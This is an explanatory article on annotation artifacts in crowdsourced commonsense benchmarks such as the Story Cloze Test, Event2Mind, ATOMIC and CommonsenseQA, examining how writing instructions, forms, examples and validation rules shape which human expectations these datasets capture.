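# Annotation artifacts in crowdsourced commonsense benchmarks, and what these datasets sample of human expectations

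## How crowdworkers are asked what people expect

Commonsense benchmarks are collections of short test items about everyday life. Researchers use them to check whether a language model's answers match what people expect, such as that someone who drinks coffee wants to wake up, or that a family will be sad to lose its beach house. An expectation here is what a person considers likely, normal or intended in a described situation.

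Several of the best-known commonsense datasets appeared between 2016 and 2018, and crowdworkers wrote much of their text. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through a website, usually Amazon Mechanical Turk. They followed instructions and earned cents per item, and their sentences contain patterns that come from the writing task rather than from the world. An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from how people wrote or selected the items and that gives away the intended answer.

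Researchers turned to crowdworkers because other sources of commonsense knowledge worked badly. People seldom write down what everybody knows, a problem called reporting bias, and Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) give this as their reason in *ATOMIC* for asking people instead of extracting expectations from existing text. Models trained on news articles learned little about daily life, and personal blogs were hard to learn from. Older knowledge bases held other kinds of facts. Sap and colleagues found that 99.8% of the relations in OpenCyc, a collection of about two million logical statements, were definitions, classifications or rules for formatting text. OpenCyc can place a lobe of the lung in a hierarchy of objects, but it has almost nothing on why somebody would call the police.

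One test item can illustrate most of the terms that recur in this work. Karen's new roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. A model must choose between two endings: Karen became good friends with her roommate, or Karen hated her roommate. The first is the gold answer, which the dataset counts as correct, and the second is a distractor, a wrong answer offered alongside it. Elicitation is the whole procedure researchers use to get people to state what they expect, including the question, the examples, the form and the pay. In validation, other workers judge the written items and the researchers drop the disputed ones.

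A partial-input test shows whether a dataset contains artifacts. The researcher hides part of each item, usually the question or the story, and trains a model on the rest. The term "annotation artifact" comes from one such study, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which examined the dataset SNLI. Workers had read an image caption and written one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. A simple text classifier that never saw the captions sorted 67% of the test sentences into the right category, compared with 34% for always choosing the most frequent category. Several of the workers' habits seem to have left clues. Negations such as "nobody" were typical of the false sentences, general words such as "animal" were typical of the true ones, and the sentences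 that might be true tended to be longer. No single telltale word was very frequent, so the classifier must have drawn on many clues.

### Stories and their endings

*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced ROCStories, a corpus of five-sentence stories meant to capture many ordinary events in their causal and temporal order. The researchers paid 932 Mechanical Turk workers to write the stories and let them choose their own topics, because pilot rounds had shown that this gave the best stories. Each story needed a beginning and an ending, with something happening in between. Sentences could not exceed 70 characters, and workers could not use quotations or slang.

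Workers also saw examples of good and bad stories. In one bad story, a puppy challenges a kitten to a game of basketball; the good version gives the same plot to Bill and Sam, because stories had to be realistic. Another bad example praises a city's restaurants and concerts but describes no events, while the good story shown with it includes a hurricane. Applicants first had to pass a test in which they judged five stories. The researchers then read submissions, sent the writers detailed feedback and often paid bonuses to the best of them. The average payment was 26 cents per story, and the median working time was a little over two minutes. The first release contained 49,255 approved stories.

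A sentence-ordering test gives some evidence that strangers share the expectations in these stories. Mostafazadeh and colleagues scrambled the sentences of 50 randomly drawn stories and had five workers put each story back in order. Of the 250 attempts, 82.4% restored the original order exactly. Some of this success comes from knowing how people tell stories rather than how events unfold. Workers placed first and last sentences most reliably, as one would expect if openings introduce characters and endings conclude. But they still placed the middle sentences correctly about 86 to 91% of the time.

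The researchers then used the stories to build the Story Cloze Test. They drew 13,500 stories, removed the fifth sentence from each, and showed the remaining four to a new group of 282 workers, who were paid ten cents per case. For each story, one worker wrote both a right ending and a wrong ending. Each ending had to mention at least one character from the story and be realistic and sensible when read by itself. The second condition was meant to keep the wrong endings from being absurd, but it did not stop workers from writing the two endings in different styles.

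To validate the cases, three further workers rated each story with its right ending and with its wrong ending. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept a case only if all three gave the right version the top mark and none gave it to the wrong one, which left 3,742 cases. They report human accuracy of 100% on these, which follows from the selection rule because they had already discarded every case on which their raters differed.

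They also saw the risk that an ending might be recognisable without its story. One of their baselines ignored the story and picked the ending whose main event had more search-engine hits. It scored 52.0% on the test set, against 51.3% for always choosing the first ending. Gururangan and colleagues recount that models trained on the endings alone later reached state-of-the-art results. The baseline was effectively a partial-input test, which can detect only cues that its model is able to pick up, and it missed the cue in the endings because that cue was not the frequency of the event.

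### From a cup of coffee to a row in a file

Stories contain expectations that nobody asked about directly. In *Event2Mind*, Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers why a person does something and how people feel afterwards. Their corpus has 24,716 event phrases, including "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", which can illustrate the whole procedure.

The phrase comes from existing text. The researchers used a parser to extract verb phrases from ROCStories, the Spinn3r blog collection and a Google dataset of phrases counted in English books. They replaced people with placeholders such as PersonX and PersonY. They kept phrases with two to four content words (the coffee phrase has three, "drinks", "cup" and "coffee") that appeared at least five times in the stories, at least 100 times in the blogs, or among the top 10,000 in the book data. If an object did not appear often enough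 with its verb, they replaced it with a blank, as in "PersonX eats ___ for dinner". They added idioms from Wiktionary separately, to cover expressions whose meaning does not follow from their words. Rashkin and colleagues do not say which of the three sources the coffee phrase came from, but it was included because it was common there.

Three Mechanical Turk workers then filled in a form for each event, for ten cents apiece. They first judged whether the event made enough sense to answer the remaining questions, then whether PersonX willingly causes it. Workers who ticked "yes" had to complete a sentence of the form "PersonX wants to ...", with two more lines for optional extra reasons and a request not to reuse words from the event. Workers then wrote how PersonX typically feels afterwards, again with up to three answers. Finally, they answered whether the event affects anyone else and,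 if so, how those people typically feel.

For the cup of coffee, the published answers are that PersonX wanted "to wake up" and "to feel more energized", and that PersonX then feels alert, awake and refreshed. The entry for other people's reactions is NONE. According to the documentation of AllenNLP, a software library for language research, each row in the released file has columns for the event's source, the event, the intents, PersonX's reactions and the reactions of others. The same event can appear in several rows with quite different contents. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, one row for "PersonX finds ___ in PersonX's lives" gives a single intent, to feel peaceful, while the next row gives three, including to expand a religious world-view.

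Rashkin and colleagues held that an event has several correct answers with different weights, so they did not regard such differences as errors. Someone who has just taken a test, for example, may feel relieved, stressed or both. On the yes-or-no questions, their workers agreed moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.45 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No second group of workers validated the written answers. The researchers did, at their own discretion, remove workers with high disagreement rates, which can exclude people with unusual expectations as well as careless ones.

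ATOMIC extends the same method. Sap and colleagues took 24,313 base events from much the same sources and collected nine types of answer for them. They kept PersonX's intent, PersonX's reaction and the reactions of others. The six new types are what PersonX needed to do beforehand, what PersonX wants to do next, what happens to PersonX as a result, what sort of person PersonX seems to be, what other people want to do next and what happens to them. The researchers divided the nine types among four tasks. They had up to three workers answer for each type, with up to four answers each, and paid them more than 12 dollars an hour. The resulting dataset contains 877,108 if-then statements.

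For "PersonX drinks coffee", Sap and colleagues mention two possible needs, brewing the coffee or buying it. They wanted several answers from each worker to capture such alternatives. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", the dataset lists putting the coffee in the filter as a need, and adding cream and sugar as what PersonX wants to do next. Someone who makes coffee in a pot on the stove would probably not have thought of the filter.

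To spot-check ATOMIC, five workers judged the answers for 100 events and accepted 86.2% of them on average, from 78% for descriptions of PersonX's character to 95% for PersonX's feelings. This check estimated the quality of the whole collection but did not clean it item by item. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning*, the entry "none" means that a worker deliberately gave an empty answer, while an empty list means that no worker dealt with that type of answer for the event. An empty list is therefore not evidence that people expect nothing.

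### Questions written to fit an answer

Unlike Event2Mind and ATOMIC, *COMMONSENSEQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is a multiple-choice test. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues chose the answers before anyone wrote a question. They used ConceptNet, a large graph in which labelled links connect everyday concepts, and drew from it one source concept and three target concepts that have the same link to it. For example, "river" came with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", all places where a river can be.

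A worker then wrote three questions that mentioned the river, each with exactly one of the three targets as its answer. One worker asked where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet; the gold answer is the bridge, and the waterfall and the valley are distractors. The worker added two more distractors, one from ConceptNet and one the worker made up, which was supposed to look plausible but be easy for a human to dismiss. The instructions prohibited words strongly associated with the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door". Two other workers tried each question, and it stayed in the dataset if at least one of them chose the gold answer. The final dataset has 12,247 questions, which cost 33 cents each.

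The choice of distractors largely determines how hard such a test is. BERT-large, the best model in the original experiments, answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. When Talmor and colleagues kept the questions and gold answers but replaced the difficult distractors with random concepts from ConceptNet, the same model reached 92.3%. A score on a multiple-choice test therefore depends on the particular wrong answers offered as well as on what the model expects.

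### Five selections between a population and a dataset

A single correct answer per situation is a poor description of what these procedures are meant to capture, because people differ even about simple statements. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used 4,407 statements rated by 2,046 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker indicated whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who rated the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up, 12 agreed. For the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% of raters agreed, but every rater believed that most others would. What people believe can therefore differ from what they think others believe, and a worker filling in the Event2Mind form, which asks how PersonX "typically"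 feels, could have reported either.

The target is better described as a distribution, meaning the share of some population that holds each expectation about a given situation. A dataset is a good or bad sample from that distribution. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) recommend a similar view of annotation in general. Drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews, they map the decisions that shape annotated data, from the choice of material to the final choice of labels, and note that teams often treat these decisions as defaults and leave them undocumented. For datasets of expectations, the decisions reduce to five selections.

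What these datasets sample depends first on which situations are selected. A frequency threshold includes common events such as drinking coffee and excludes those people rarely write about. More than half of the events that crowdworkers explained for Event2Mind (13,627 of 24,716) occur in ROCStories, a collection of stories that other crowdworkers were paid 26 cents each to make up. ATOMIC draws on the same stories, so agreement between these datasets is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be.

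In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) compare labelling with survey research and point out that Mechanical Turk workers are younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. These differences need not distort the data, but bias arises when whatever leads people to take up the work also influences their answers, as it would if a survey on health insurance recruited people in doctors' waiting rooms. The number of people who answer also matters. The most prolific worker wrote 3,057 of the ROCStories, and ten workers wrote more than 85% of the CommonsenseQA questions.

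The form also affects which motives workers give. Event2Mind's workers had to complete "PersonX wants to ...", which suits a goal such as waking up but is a poor fit for habit, although plenty of people drink coffee because they always do at that hour. The request to avoid words from the event discourages workers from writing what may be the most common motive, that PersonX wanted some coffee.

Even when an expectation fits the form, workers can record it only if it comes to mind in time. Survey researchers divide answering into understanding the question, searching memory, combining what was found, and matching it to the available options. People often cut this process short and settle for the first reasonable answer, which Eckman and colleagues discuss as satisficing. Two optional lines on a ten-cent form encourage this. The dataset records what people think of first, which may differ from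 what they would accept as likely if somebody suggested it.

Validators make the last selection, and the rule applied to their responses affects what kinds of expectation remain in the dataset. Suppose that 80% of a population would give a story's right ending the top mark. The probability that three randomly chosen raters would all do so is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the Story Cloze rule would exclude about half of such endings for this reason alone. If 95% would give the ending the top mark, its chance of passing rises to 86%. CommonsenseQA's rule is far more lenient. A question whose gold answer only half the population would choose still passes three times out of four. Harvey and colleagues caution that annotators can agree because they share a mistaken assumption, so agreement does not establish that an answer is valid.

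All this fits into one expression. For a given situation, the frequency of an expectation *e* among the stored answers is roughly proportional to

Σ A(w) · H(w, e) · F(e) · M(w, e) · V(e),

where the sum runs over all people *w* in the population. H is 1 if the person holds the expectation and 0 if not. A is the chance that this person does the task, F the chance that the form leaves room for the expectation, M the chance that it comes to the person's mind and V the chance that validators keep it. Only if A, F, M and V are the same for everyone and for every expectation do the stored frequencies match the population's. The choice of situations sits outside the sum and determines whether there are any answers at all. Distractors are outside it too, because workers invented them to order and need not have held them as expectations.

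An artifact, as defined here, is a trace of one of the selections that also reveals the label, meaning which answer counts as correct. Many intents in Event2Mind begin with "to", which is a trace of the form but doesn't reveal the label as long as intents are compared only with other intents. The "to" would become an artifact if someone built a multiple-choice test from the file and used reactions such as "alert" as distractors for intents. Gururangan and colleagues make the related point about SNLI that artifacts do not make any single item wrong, and that the problem is the distribution of the sample.

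A dataset can therefore be free of exploitable cues and still be a poor sample. Ten like-minded coffee drinkers could write answers in such a uniform style that no classifier could tell the right ones from the wrong ones, but the gold answers would still be the expectations of ten people. Exploitable cues can also appear in a dataset whose gold answers are representative. A careful survey of a whole country might yield gold answers that represent its people very well, but if a different group then wrote distractors twice as long, a model could pass the test by counting words.

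## Right and wrong endings are written in different styles

The Story Cloze Test has a subtler form of this problem. The same workers wrote its right and wrong endings, and their average lengths differ by only about a quarter of a word. A simple classifier can still often tell them apart without the story. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* by comparing endings written under three different instructions.

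In one example from Schwartz and colleagues, John likes a girl at work and acts silly to get her attention. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him more. The worker who invented the story ended it with the girl feeling flattered and asking John on a date. A second worker, who saw only the first four sentences, wrote a right ending in which the girl finds this charming and gives him another chance. The second worker also had to write a wrong ending, and wrote "John was happy about being rejected." The researchers call these the original, right and wrong endings.

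They trained a logistic regression classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text and turns the sum into a probability. The features were the number of words in the ending, sequences of one to five words, and sequences of four characters. In the word sequences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels to capture how a sentence is built rather than what it is about. The classifier scored each ending separately, without the four preceding sentences, so it could not compare an ending with its story.

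ROCStories contains no wrong endings, so Schwartz and colleagues trained their classifier on the development half of the Story Cloze Test (3,366 endings, with another 374 for tuning) and tested it on the 3,742 endings in the other half. The classifier distinguished right from wrong endings with 64.5% accuracy, original from right endings with 68.5%, and original from wrong endings with 75.6%. Guessing would give 50% in each comparison.

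The same classifier scored 72.4% on the Story Cloze task, where a model must choose between two endings. Schwartz and colleagues in effect chose the ending that the classifier rated more likely to be right. They kept its labels if the two endings got different ones, and if both got the same label, they reversed the one with the lower probability.

Choosing is easier than labelling because the right ending only has to score higher than its partner. Suppose the classifier gives the right ending a 45% probability of being right and the wrong one 30%. Judging them separately, it would label both wrong and be mistaken about the first, but the comparison still picks the right ending. A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong endings follow two normal distributions of equal width whose means lie *d*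 standard deviations apart. Accuracy is then Φ(*d*/2) on single endings and Φ(*d*/√2) on pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 64.5% on single endings implies a *d* of about 0.74, which predicts about 70% on pairs. The remaining two points or so may arise because the two endings share a writer and a story, and a feature that raises or lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the comparison.

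Schwartz and colleagues then took the story into account with a neural language model trained on ROCStories. They first chose the ending that the model gave the higher probability after the story, but this was right in only 55% of cases, partly because some endings use rarer words whatever the story. Dividing this probability by the ending's probability without the story corrects for this and raised the score to 67.7%. The language model and the style features together reached 75.2%, which won a competition between eight teams at the Association for Computational Linguistics' *2nd Workshop on Linking Models of Lexical, Sentential and Discourse-level Semantics* (2017). Most of the improvement over the best earlier result, 58.5%, came from the endings alone, and adding the story raised the score by only 2.8 points.

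Other researchers found the same weakness independently. Cai, Tu and Gimpel published *Pay Attention to the Ending* (2017) at about the same time, and Schwartz and colleagues list its endings-only model at 72.5%. In *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017), Mihaylov and Frank represented each ending by the average of its word embeddings (lists of numbers that reflect a word's meaning) and reached up to 71.7% without the story and 72.4% with it. Stronger models score higher on the endings alone. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports 80.6% for a BERT-based classifier given only the endings and 90.1% when it also had the story.

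Gururangan, Schwartz and colleagues reported a parallel finding for inference data in 2018. They tested both SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI dataset. They classified about 53% of MultiNLI's sentences correctly without using the text the workers had responded to, compared with about 35% from always choosing the most frequent category.

### The cues

Original endings average 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. Original and right endings contain more pronouns than wrong ones. "And" is most common in original endings and least common in wrong ones. Exclamation marks are typical of original endings, and wrong endings contain more negative words such as "hates".

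The classifier's weights also show grammatical differences. Right endings more often finish with a past-tense verb and more often contain adjectives or an infinitive such as "to go". Wrong endings tend to begin with a name and finish with a common noun. About 55% of the endings in the comparison of right with wrong began with a name, against 39% in the comparison of original with right. Right endings made up half of each set, so wrong endings must have begun with a name about 31 percentage points more often than original endings. In John's story, for example, the wrong ending begins with "John" and the original one with "She".

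Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, repeated the analysis and also found that fragments of negation such as "not" and "sn't", and the word "pizza", were more common in wrong endings. They suspect that workers sometimes wrote a wrong ending by replacing the object of a right one with the first common thing they could think of.

They also scored the mood of each ending with VADER, a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative. Right endings averaged 0.146 and wrong endings 0.011, a difference far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Yet a classifier that used only length, mood and grammatical complexity got just 50.3%, despite the clear difference in mood. A classifier that used only word sequences got 69.7%, and one that used all the features got 71.5%. Most of the usable signal is therefore spread across many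 small differences in wording, and a researcher who compared only average lengths would have found a real difference but missed most of that signal.

### Why the precautions failed

When one worker writes both endings of a pair, a model can't identify the right ending by recognising its writer's style, as it could if one group had written all the right endings and another all the wrong ones. Someone who likes long sentences or exclamation marks will tend to use them in both. But the same person may still write right and wrong endings differently. A worker who writes "he" when continuing a story sensibly and "John" when spoiling it leaves a clue in every pair.

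Mostafazadeh and colleagues also tried nine baselines, which scored between 47.8% and 58.5% on the test set. Eight of them measured how well an ending matched its story: shared words, similar meaning, similar mood, or events that often occur together. These eight could not use cues that lay entirely in the ending. The ninth, a search-engine baseline, looked only at the ending's main event. None of the nine learned from labelled examples of wrong endings, because the training stories all had proper endings and the researchers used the validation cases only for tuning. Schwartz and colleagues succeeded with a model much simpler than some of these, largely because they trained it on wrong endings.

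Another reason the two mood-based baselines failed is that they relied on the sentiment classifier in Stanford's CoreNLP software, which missed a difference that is easy to find with a dictionary of emotional words. When Sharma and colleagues ran the classifier on the endings, right and wrong ones received almost identical average scores (2.04 and 2.02).

### What the comparison proves about the writers

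The difference in style between right and wrong endings is good evidence that the instruction changed how people wrote. The same people wrote both endings for the same stories, so the choice of writers or topics cannot explain it. The comparison between original and right endings is weaker evidence because different groups of workers wrote the stories and the new endings, at different rates of pay. The 68.5% therefore reflects both the effect of continuing somebody else's story and ordinary differences between writers.

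Two other factors could have increased the gap between right and wrong endings. Schwartz and colleagues studied only the pairs that had survived validation, which presumably favoured obviously wrong endings. They also divided the surviving cases into halves at random, so a prolific worker's endings could appear in both. One worker wrote 1,461 of the 13,500 cases, so the classifier may have learned a few individuals' habits in writing wrong endings as well as general ones.

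"Style" is also not quite accurate for what the classifier picked up. Schwartz and colleagues define it as features of writing that do not depend on content. Their word sequences fit this definition, but their character sequences can capture content, since four letters are enough to spell "hate" or most of "pizza". Character sequences were the most informative feature type, with 63.9% on their own against 61.2% for word sequences. Mihaylov and Frank did nearly as well on the task with features that represent meaning. Right and wrong endings evidently differ in content as well as style. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the easiest way to contradict a story is often to add a "not".

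The organisers of the Association for Computational Linguistics competition left open whether the endings-only model had found an artifact of this test or something general about how stories end. One piece of evidence is that wrong endings open with a name more often than right endings, which in turn do so more often than original endings. Right and original endings are both sensible, so an opening name cannot in itself be a sign of incoherence. A more likely explanation is that workers who wrote new endings had to mention a character and produce a sentence that made sense by itself, and a name does both. That accounts for the difference between right and original endings, but not for the extra names in wrong ones.

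Schwartz and colleagues suggest that writing something deliberately incoherent may put people in a mental state similar to lying, which is mentally demanding. Earlier research had found that deceptive texts have shorter sentences, fewer pronouns and more negative words than truthful ones, and wrong endings share all three properties. They say this hypothesis needs more investigation and acknowledge that writing a wrong ending is not the same as deceiving anybody. Their only data on the workers were the sentences they wrote. Three shared features are weak evidence for a shared cause, especially when the task could explain some of them more simply. For example, workers may have used negative words because they were trying to spoil a cheerful story.

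A later experiment with language models makes the psychological explanation less necessary. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A BERT classifier given only the resulting sentences classified 86 to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the workers' sentences. When GPT-4 had to contradict an image caption, it often reused a few activities, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times among its roughly 134,000 sentences. A classifier trained on the workers' sentences was more accurate on GPT-4's (88%) than on the workers' own.

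So changing the instructions can recognisably change the wording of a language model, which is neither tired nor uneasy about saying something false. The experiment does not rule out a role for mental states in people. The models learned from human text, possibly including SNLI itself, and may have copied habits that began with human effort or discomfort. Proebsting and Poliak found little word overlap between the models' sentences and the workers', which makes direct copying unlikely but does not rule out copied habits.

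If instructions create the cues, other instructions should be able to reduce them. COPA, an older commonsense test, pairs a premise, such as putting a plate in the sink, with two candidate causes or effects. Its writers had to be as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier scored 53.2% on COPA, close to chance. They take this as a sign that simple instructions may help, but COPA has only 1,000 questions, so the classifier may have had too few examples to detect some cues.

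### What a wrong ending samples

Workers base a right ending on what they expect to happen and a wrong ending on their idea of how an expectation might fail, and they seem to reuse a few standard ideas for the wrong ones. Sammy, whose coffee grinder is broken, puts his beans in a plastic bag and tries to crush them with a hammer. In the wrong ending, he was not that much into coffee. Gina has searched for her phone and runs out to look in the car. In the wrong ending, she no longer wants it. Both workers kept the situation and reversed the character's attitude. Neither wrote an ending in which a reasonable plan goes slightly wrong. For example, Gina might have found the phone in the living room, where she had already looked, and a model would have needed the details of the story to reject that ending.

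Other wrong endings reverse the story's mood. In one example from Flor and Somasundaran, who took part in the Association for Computational Linguistics competition, Ron is ecstatic about his new landscaping job and finishes a lawn early, but then his boss fires him for insubordination. They wrote a rule that adds up the emotional words in the story and picks the ending with the matching mood. It chose correctly in 60.7% of the 1,610 test cases that contained enough emotional words. They also found other types of wrong ending, including impossible ones, such as Stacey getting back in her car and driving to work after it is destroyed in an accident.

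Detecting a reversal of mood requires reading the story, but reversals can still affect the average mood of the endings. Right endings are mildly cheerful on average, so their opposites will be mildly gloomy. If some wrong endings had exactly the opposite mood of the right endings they were paired with, and the rest had the same mood, about 46% would be reversals, based on the averages reported by Sharma and colleagues. Other mixtures would produce the same averages, so this is only a rough indication of how common reversing the mood may have been.

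Wrong endings are therefore a poor sample of what people consider unlikely. They are the violations that workers thought of and no validator found acceptable, and some would not be unusual in life. In one story, Jim runs up a debt of 10,000 dollars on his first credit card and realises that he was foolish. In the right ending he devises a plan for repayment, and in the wrong one he decides to open another card, as plenty of people in debt do. The second ending is wrong because raters judged whether the five sentences made a coherent story, and in a coherent story a character who has just seen his mistake does not usually repeat it in the next sentence. A model that chooses the repayment plan matches the raters' judgment of the story, but they might have answered differently if asked what a real graduate in Jim's position would do.

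## How writers, examples and forms shape the answers

Some of the cues in the Story Cloze endings may be the habits of a few prolific writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, used BERT to test for this problem in three other datasets for which they knew who had written each item. These were CommonsenseQA, MultiNLI and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that workers wrote from scientific facts.

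| | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 11,096 | 5,457 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 132 | 84 | 380 |
| Share of items from the five busiest writers | 70% | 53% | 22% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 53.6% | 52.2% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identity | 55.3% | 56.4% | 84.5% |
| F1 score for recognising the busiest writers | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.8 (top writer) | below 0.5 |
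| Change in accuracy on unseen minor writers, in points | −9.5 to +6.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Geva and colleagues first added a code to each item identifying its writer. Accuracy rose in all three datasets, so knowing the writer helps predict the answer. CommonsenseQA's gain of 1.7 points could be chance (p = 0.12). MultiNLI's gain is just as small but almost certainly real, because the test covered far more items.

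The model also had to identify who wrote each item, assigning it to one of the five writers who wrote the most items or to "other". Judged by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, it recognised the main CommonsenseQA writers very well but the MultiNLI writers badly.

For the last row of the table, Geva and colleagues chose five groups of five minor writers in each dataset, kept all their items out of training, and compared accuracy on these items with accuracy on a random set of the same size. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was much lower on every group's items than on the random set. The CommonsenseQA results are hard to interpret because each group had written only about 44 to 100 questions, so chance alone can easily shift accuracy by five points or more.

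Results for the busiest writers were also mixed. When the researchers held out one writer at a time, accuracy was sometimes higher than on random items, perhaps because that person wrote easy questions. To separate difficulty from familiarity, they moved 10, 20 or 30% of the writer's items into the training set and kept its size constant. A few examples should make little difference if the items are simply hard, but should help a lot if the model is unfamiliar with the writer's questions. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all the busiest writers in CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and hardly changed in MultiNLI.

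Questions in CommonsenseQA come in threes that share their main options, which may explain part of the gain. A model that has seen "bridge" as the answer to one river question could learn to avoid it when the same options come up again. Geva and colleagues do not report keeping such questions together, so their result may reflect familiarity with the options as well as with the writer.

Gururangan and colleagues found cues in MultiNLI's sentences too, so its small effects don't mean that it has few artifacts. If these cues were the quirks of a few people, the model should have done much worse on new writers. Most of the cues are probably habits that many writers share, and all the writers had read the same instructions.

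### Examples in the instructions

Crowdworkers usually see a few examples before they write their own items. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected the instructions for 14 benchmarks, identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, and searched the finished datasets for it. On average, 73% of the examples and about 60% of the collected items had the pattern.

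MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, is an extreme case. All three of its examples about the duration of events begin with "how long", and so do 88% of the questions workers wrote. In PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, "how do" or "how can" occurs in 67% of the examples and about 43% of the items. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in what workers wrote than in the examples. For instance, "What is the name" questions make up 36% of the examples for Quoref, a reading test, but 57% of its training questions.

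These figures alone don't prove that the examples caused the repetition, since "how long" is also the normal way to ask about duration in English. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions, with and without the examples. The share of duration questions using "how long" was 68% with the examples and 38% without them. For Quoref, the share using "What is the name" fell from 32% to 8% when the examples were removed. The students were not crowdworkers, and each percentage is based on at most 50 questions. Still, the experiment suggests that the examples nearly doubled the use of "how long", though more than a third of the questions would have used it anyway.

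This kind of repetition affects models when it leaves gaps in the training data. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on items with the pattern and tested them on items with and without it. On six datasets, the smaller T5 language model averaged 52.6 with the pattern and 44.0 without it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger one scored 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the items reduced the difference to 5.2 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one.

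Results on DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, suggest that items without the pattern are not inherently harder. A specialised model trained only on pattern items scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the others. When trained on all the items, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the low score evidently came from seeing too few questions without the pattern. T5 dates from around 2020, and its larger version was less sensitive, so current models' scores would probably fall less.

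### Mental shortcuts

Two workers with the same instructions may put very different amounts of thought into the task. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 Mechanical Turk workers write 1,225 four-option reading questions about Wikipedia passages. They recorded working time and keystrokes and looked for signs of three shortcuts known from psychology.

Malaviya and colleagues took little time and little typing as signs that a worker was satisficing, or doing just enough to complete the task. They measured the availability heuristic, a preference for whatever comes to mind first, by how often a worker typed the correct answer before the wrong ones and how often the answer came from the first or last sentence of the passage. For the representativeness heuristic, which is reliance on similarity, the signs were workers reusing their own phrasing and copying from the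 passage.

None of these signs proves that a worker took a shortcut, because a worker may think for ten minutes and then type a short question. As a check, 49 workers took cognitive reflection tests, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Their scores correlated moderately with the signs.

Malaviya and colleagues then ran partial-input tests on the questions. Guessing would give 25%, but a model without the passage got 42% right and a model without the question got 59%. These models did better on questions by workers who showed strong signs of taking shortcuts. Across workers, the models' accuracy was weakly related to time and effort and moderately related to several of the other signs, so a worker who hurries doesn't necessarily write questions that can be answered from partial input.

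The shortcuts may also harm models trained on such questions, but this is less certain. For each sign of shortcut-taking, Malaviya and colleagues trained models on questions from the third of workers who showed it most strongly, then tested them on the other workers' questions. For most signs, accuracy was about three points lower than after training on questions from randomly chosen workers, for example 83.8% instead of 86.9% for copying. Reusing one's own phrasing made no difference. However, some or all of the three-point drop could come from a harder test set, because it excluded the shortcut-takers, whose questions more often needed only word matching.

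In the same experiment, new writers caused no loss of accuracy, which makes it a useful comparison with Geva and colleagues' work. Averaged over all the runs, accuracy was 87.5% both when the training and test questions came from different, randomly chosen workers and when the researchers ignored who wrote them. The researchers had asked workers to do at most eight tasks of four questions each, which may be why no individual's habits dominated. They found no simple way to predict when workers would take shortcuts. Passage length, the density of names and the number of questions already written all had correlations close to zero.

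### What the blanks do to intents and reactions

Event2Mind and ATOMIC have no distractors, so the effects of their forms appear in the answers. According to Rashkin and colleagues, intents in Event2Mind average 3.4 words and reactions 1.5. The opening "PersonX wants to" needs a verb and often an object, while a single adjective completes "PersonX feels". A worker who thinks PersonX would be relieved to have finished a test but worried about the result will probably write only one of these feelings, or put them on separate lines as if they were alternatives. In ATOMIC, descriptions of PersonX's character average 1.0 word, compared with 3.3 for answers that describe events.

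The difference in length doesn't prove a template effect. English has short names for feelings, so people might give one-word answers on any form. Rashkin and colleagues used only one form, so they had no other form to compare it with.

The rules about blank answers have a clearer effect. Workers who accepted an event as meaningful had to state how PersonX feels afterwards, even if most people would feel nothing, but they could leave the reactions of others blank. The researchers changed these blanks to "none". Workers judged that only 26% of events affect other people, so "none" is by far the most common reaction of others. This makes the models look better than they are. The stored answer was among the model's ten best guesses 66 to 69% of the time for others' reactions, but only 31 to 44% of the time for PersonX's intents and reactions. Rashkin and colleagues also attribute the high score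 to how common "none" is.

They also deleted "to" and "to be" from the start of the intents before training. This removes the visible sign of the form's influence, but the answers are still goals.

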